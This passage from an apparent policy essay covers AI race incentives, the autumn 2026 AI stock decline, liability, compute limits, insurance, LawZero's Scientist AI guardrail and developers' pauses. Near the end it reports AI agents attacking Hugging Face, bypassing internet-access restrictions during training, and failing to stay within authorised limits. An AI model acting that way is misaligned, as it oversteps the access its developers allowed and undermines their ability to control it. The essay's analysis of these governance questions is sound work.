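Extra rivals raise the danger in both columns, and so does more information. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, because people usually expect openness to help. The percentages mean little outside the model, which has one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, and customers may leave a developer whose agents cause damage. The model also leaves out that information can help rivals verify an agreement to slow down.

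Later research has examined how competitors behave in a race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but added to a private risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. People's choices depended on what their opponents did, their own early choices and their fear of falling behind, as well as their attitude to risk. These results may not carry over from volunteers to company boards, but a board that answers to investors has at least as much reason to worry about falling behind.

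The pressure isn't necessarily a reason to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a cautious strategy can be in a country's own interest, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. They dispute the common view that rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably take time and resources from safety research and encourage secrecy.

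Raising money can increase the pressure on a developer to release a model, even without a close rival. The developer usually commits the money to long contracts for chips and data centres, then needs revenue to pay for them. Suppose it owes $70 billion over the next year, close to what Anthropic owed in September, and a new model would bring in $2 billion a month. Three more months of testing would delay $6 billion in sales, or about 9% of the year's commitments.

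But a developer with a large reserve, as Anthropic had even before its stock offering, can afford that delay more easily than one that needs the revenue to pay next month's bills. The pressure is probably greatest on developers that have signed large contracts without raising the money to cover them.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The fall in technology stocks in late 2026 was a partial test of what happens when money becomes scarcer. Nvidia and the Nasdaq index both closed at record highs on 6 October. By 5 November, Nvidia had lost nearly $1.4 trillion in market value, about $448 billion of it that day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. On 16 November the Nasdaq was more than 10% below its record, Financial Express reported in *Wall Street reels from AI selloff as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic IPO loom* (2026).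 An index of chip makers that had more than doubled between January and mid-June was by then up only about 43% for the year.

Investors worried that spending on data centres would not pay for itself and that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made tighter regulation more likely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31.5% in a day, but they fell again over the next two days.

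Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day of trading but dropped below the $83 offer price on 24 November, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*. They fell another 7% the next day. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, lost 10.6%, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost nearly 15%, International Business Times reported in *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*.

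A company keeps the money it has raised even if its share price later falls. Anthropic kept the proceeds of the record offering it completed in the middle of the decline. The price matters when a company next needs capital, because if its shares have fallen by a third, it has to sell 50% more of them to raise the same sum.

Companies that build data centres with borrowed money were in a weaker position. HeadTopics reported that high interest rates were making it harder to borrow for the industry's growth. The decline therefore probably raised the cost of capital for frontier developers' suppliers before it limited the developers themselves. Higher rents or cancelled projects could still affect the developers later.

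There is little sign that frontier spending fell. As of 5 November, there were no reports of Nvidia customers cancelling orders, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*. The same article cited a JPMorgan forecast of about $900 billion in AI spending worldwide for 2026. But developers order capacity long in advance, so a cut might not show for months. Accounts for October to December, due in early 2027, will provide better evidence.

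If the decline halved compute growth for a year and growth then recovered, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies a delay of about six months. A long period of flat investment would cause a much longer delay, as in the example where a thousandfold gain took 12 years.

### What developers might do with less money

The autumn decline was too recent to show how developers behave when capital is scarce. Most predictably, they would favour products that bring in money quickly. A developer short of cash could sell customers some of the compute it uses for research, which would raise revenue now but slow work on its next model.

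Companies that need sales sooner might still build autonomous products, because coding agents already sell well and bring in more revenue the longer they run. A company with a smaller budget might also want an agent to do work it now pays people to do. But Uber responded to high bills by limiting use, and a customer in that position may prefer a cheap model that answers a question and stops. Tighter budgets would probably encourage autonomy on bounded jobs with clear savings and discourage experiments with expensive, open-ended ones.

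The effect of scarce capital on safety is harder to predict. Developers short of money might shorten long tests, which delay revenue, and cut safety research, whose benefits mostly go to other people. But scarce capital could also force weaker developers out of the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 67% when no team's capability is known.

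If all developers run short of money together, each can slow down without falling further behind the others, but a developer that runs short alone has more reason to take risks to keep up. The autumn decline affected developers unevenly, because Anthropic had just completed its offering, while OpenAI had yet to list its shares and might have to do so in a weaker market.

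## Ways to steer investment toward safer systems

A government can also try to change what developers build, regardless of how much they spend. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology figures signed a letter asking policymakers to create incentives and institutions that would steer AI toward benefiting humanity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). There is good evidence that incentives can redirect research, but most of that evidence comes from energy and cars, where officials can measure the harm they want to reduce.

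### How fuel prices redirected car research

Economists call the underlying theory directed technical change. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can use a clean input or a dirty one, and in which scientists work on whichever promises more profit. In simplified form, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

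R = (1 + q) × (1 + t)ᵉ × (C/D)ᵏ,

where C and D are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, t is a tax on the dirty input, q is a subsidy for clean research and e measures how easily one input replaces the other. If they are good substitutes, k is positive, so the technology that is ahead attracts more research and moves further ahead.

Suppose e is 3, k is 4/3 and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one. Without policy, R is about 0.40, and scientists choose dirty research. A 20% tax raises R to 0.69, and a 46% subsidy would then make clean research as profitable as dirty research. If the government waits until the clean technology is only a quarter as productive, the subsidy needed alongside the same tax rises to about 267%. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore favoured acting early. They also found that temporary policies can be enough, because once the clean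 technology is ahead, profit alone keeps scientists working on it.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They counted only inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan, which screened out most trivial ones. That left 6,419 clean patents, for technologies such as electric and hybrid cars, and 18,652 dirty ones, for combustion engines.

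Many things besides fuel prices changed over the period, so the researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each company. They averaged national prices, including taxes, and gave more weight to countries where the company had filed more of its patents before 1986. They then studied how companies' patenting responded to these different price changes from 1986 to 2005.

A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. In the version of the study published in 2016, the fall in dirty patents was closer to 5%, according to *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022). Companies with 10% more past combustion patents produced about 5.6% more new combustion patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. Government subsidies for clean research had no clear effect, perhaps because most of that money went to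 fuel efficiency.

Later studies support the main result. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a comparison of similar European firms, only some of which had plants large enough to be covered by the European Union's carbon market. Low-carbon patents rose by 30% at the firms the market covered. Rules can work as well as prices. After the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, patents on substitutes rose by 400% relative to patents on similar molecules. Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies don't patent many of their inventions and never sell many of those they patent.

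### Where the comparison with AI fails

Danger from AI is harder to tax than carbon, mainly because officials have no standard unit for measuring it. A litre of petrol releases a known amount of carbon whoever burns it. A tax on "agents" would encourage companies to call their products something else. A tax on computing would also fall on chatbots and weather models, and a tax on reported incidents would mainly punish developers that report them.

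Officials would also have to predict how people will use a system. EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* raises this objection to policies that favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, because one program can do either. The objection also applies to taxing systems by how dangerous they are, since a customer can turn a chatbot into an agent after the developer has paid the lower tax.

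Research on clean cars is fairly separate from research on dirty ones, but chatbots and agents share most of their training, so a subsidy for chatbots would also pay for part of the next agent. And while halving emissions prevents a good deal of damage, halving the number of dangerous agents may achieve little if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Timing is another problem. Much of the response to energy prices comes within five years, which is quick for the energy industry. If the time horizons of AI agents keep doubling every four months, they will double 15 times in five years.

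*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a more general objection to putting a price on harm: firms may treat a tax as permission to carry on, which matters most when the harm is irreversible. The paper concludes that carefully designed AI taxes can still have a role alongside other policies.

### Liability for the riskiest combination

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He would make the developers and operators of such systems strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges.

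A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or is reliably controllable. Aguirre's examples include a robotaxi, which is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general model that cannot act alone. Investors would have a financial reason to prefer those designs. A firm that had to pay for all the harm its agents caused would also have no incentive to deploy them where that harm exceeded its own gain.

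Some theoretical work supports this approach. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* models a choice between two technologies when nobody is certain which is harmful, and finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed beforehand. Catalini and colleagues also recommend making firms bear the cost of rare but extreme failures.

The main objection to liability is that courts act after the harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Joint liability and criminal charges help because they reach other companies and executives, but neither helps if nobody is left to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right tool for preventing large-scale risks, but he proposes it because legislators could introduce it sooner than full regulation. He would also let judges order a halt to dangerous training.

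A developer might claim the exemption for passive models for a model that a customer can turn into an agent in an afternoon. To prevent this, the exemption would have to depend on what customers can make the model do as well as how the developer sells it.

### Limits on compute

Aguirre also proposes hard limits on computing. Companies would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and run, and governments would prohibit totals above 10²⁷. A second limit would cap the speed at which a model can run at 10²⁰ operations a second. Governments could enforce the limits through the few companies that make advanced chips, for example by requiring chips to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence.

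A limit like this would not affect most narrow systems. Evo 2, the DNA model, used less than 1/400 of the proposed maximum. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about half. If training compute has since grown four- or fivefold a year, the largest models passed the limit around six months after Grok 4. Investors would have less reason to fund a training run that no government would permit, and some of their money might move to specialised models.

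Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the limit after three years would be as capable as one trained today with 27 times as much computation. To keep the same cap on ability, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That would still be 17 times what Evo 2 used, but it would apply to many more companies.

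Aguirre acknowledges this problem and expects complaints about privacy and surveillance. He also writes that a limit on computing is a blunt tool that probably won't prevent disruptive general AI unless the limit is quite low. A low limit would be expensive if RAND's estimate of the growth that agents could bring is even roughly right. It would also need an agreement between at least the United States and China, since developers could otherwise train their models elsewhere.

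### Purchasing, audits and insurance

Governments are large customers and could favour safer products when they buy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) mentions scoring bids for public contracts partly on how well the AI would complement human workers. That proposal concerns jobs, but a government could also give points for safety features such as a reliable stop button, human approval of risky steps and published results from outside testers. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index would earn few points for published tests.

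Steering investment through government purchasing needs little new law, because an agency can set conditions on what it buys. But the largest developers earn most of their money from other customers, and they could sell governments a restricted version while building more autonomous systems for everyone else. Bidders would also learn to write proposals that score well.

Mandatory audits would apply to private sales too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells competing firms access to an AI system. Those firms lose money when the system fails, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the developer some reason to invest in safety even without regulation. Competition among the firms generally increases that investment.

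Audits backed by fines increase safety further and require no extra money from the regulator, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them. The model assumes that all buyers are alike, and in it the developer only has a reason to prevent failures that hurt its customers' business. A hospital will pay to avoid a wrong dose, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against an agent that attacks someone else.

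If the law required developers to insure against harm to others, insurers could give them a financial reason to make their systems safer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A fair premium would be $100 million a year, and a safety measure that halved the risk would cut it by $50 million. The developer would have a reason to adopt the measure even if regulators didn't know which measure works best.

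Insurers set prices from past losses, so AI catastrophes are hard to price because there is no record of them. Policies also have a maximum payout, so their prices leave out the worst outcomes. Insurance is a particularly poor way to fund new designs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers will not pay for speculative ways of building general AI that are unrelated to the products they already cover. Such research is expensive at the start, and much of the benefit goes to competitors.

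### Subsidies and Bengio's Scientist AI

Governments usually fund this kind of research through grants or tax relief. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama argue for using the tax system to favour safer AI, and call current investment in safety "anemic" (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025).

The largest recent subsidy for a safer design went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for it in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada.

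LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without having goals of its own. It answers questions with probabilities. In the design that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025, one part of the system proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another works out what those theories imply about a question.

Such a system could also act as a guardrail for someone else's agent, by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm:

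P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true).

Suppose three theories about what a command will do have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chances of harm under them are 0.1%, 1% and 20% respectively. The overall chance of harm is about 1.3%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the command. A system that considered only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the command.

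One objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim, then have ordinary software carry out each answer. This loop would be easy to build. Tool AI has faced the same objection since 2012.

LawZero's reply is a design, described in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), in which training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The predictor should therefore not learn to slant its answers to influence readers, which was Yudkowsky's worry about plans that people find convincing. Separate code that outsiders can audit chooses any actions, and a guardrail checks them.

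If LawZero's design works, an agent built with it would have only the goal that someone gave it, and inspectors could read that goal. This is a good answer to the fear that training will produce a hidden objective. But a person could still choose a harmful goal or remove the guardrail, and a badly worded goal could still lead to dangerous plans. The design would therefore still need controls on who can connect the predictor to what. A mathematical argument about an ideal predictor also doesn't show that a trained network will behave like one.

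The other difficulty is scale. Bengio has said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped an early demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the frontier. LawZero started with $30 million according to TRT World, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. The new public money is worth a little over US$200 million, less than the approximate cost of GPT-4.5's final training run. LawZero can save money by starting from open models, but its funding is far too small to keep pace with the leading developers.

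### Safety spending and capability spending

The available figures for spending on AI safety give a sense of scale but not a reliable total. Developers do much of the safety work themselves, and Anthropic's published accounts don't separate it from other research. The term "AI safety" also covers work as different as stopping a chatbot from insulting people and testing whether an agent will resist shutdown.

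| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for LawZero | a little over US$200 million | A maximum promised to one organisation |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal compute, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | Mostly capability work, presumably, but also safety research |
| OpenAI's fundraising, January to September 2026 | $132 billion | Money for all purposes, including any safety work |
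| Venture investment in AI, January to September 2026 | $495.5 billion | All AI companies, including those that sell AI security |

LawZero's grant equals about a week of Anthropic's spending in the second row. The comparison shows how small the best-known public alternative is, but not how much Anthropic spends on safety.

The boom in AI security start-ups adds little to investment in safety. Most of the start-ups that Help Net Security described protect agents from attackers. This work is useful, but it also makes agents easier to sell, and it doesn't establish whether an agent's own objectives are safe.

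Thompson cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of economic output a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. In the United States, 1% is about $300 billion, more than 1,000 times LawZero's grant. Such an estimate depends on how much people value their lives, how large the risk is and how far spending can reduce it.

A rough calculation, separate from Jones's model, shows how much these assumptions matter. American officials often value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spending 1% of output costs about $900 per person a year, or $9,000 over ten years, which is worthwhile if it removes at least 9% of that risk. If the risk is only 0.1%, the spending has to remove at least 90% of it to be worthwhile.

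The least certain of these assumptions is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Nobody knows what effect another billion dollars of safety research would have, and the field could not hire enough good researchers to use $300 billion next year. The estimate is a stronger argument for raising spending well above its present level than for any particular budget.

### Whether developers restrain themselves

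These measures would matter less if developers voluntarily slowed down when their systems became dangerous. They did so several times in 2026, but briefly and usually after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

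In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

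The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up sales of a finished model based on its own tests. Gray Swan has since published test results in which GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated. OpenAI kept moving toward more capable agents, but holding back one model may therefore have improved the next.

Longer commitments have been weaker. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

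In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the open letter *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither company agreed to slow down alone. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that pacing would have to apply to the whole industry.

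The White House accord of 29 September did not fill that gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor might still find a problem that a company would prefer to keep quiet, but the accord doesn't require anyone to stop training a dangerous model.

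### Who can overrule Anthropic's investors

A developer that wants to slow down may also have to resist its shareholders. Anthropic's founders have unusual protection from shareholder pressure, according to thezvi's description of the prospectus.

The public buys Class A shares, which carry votes and a claim on profits. The founders together control a single Class F share that has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares the company sells. Google and Amazon also hold shares that carry no votes on ordinary matters.

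Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its shares give it no financial stake. It could in principle appoint directors who would put safety before profit. But the founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, who receive special votes largely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. The trust will gain full control only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

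Public investors therefore can't vote to make Anthropic release a model early or to make it stop. Both decisions rest mainly with the founders. Investors can still refuse to provide more capital, which could seriously constrain the company because its computing contracts commit it to spending far more than it has raised.
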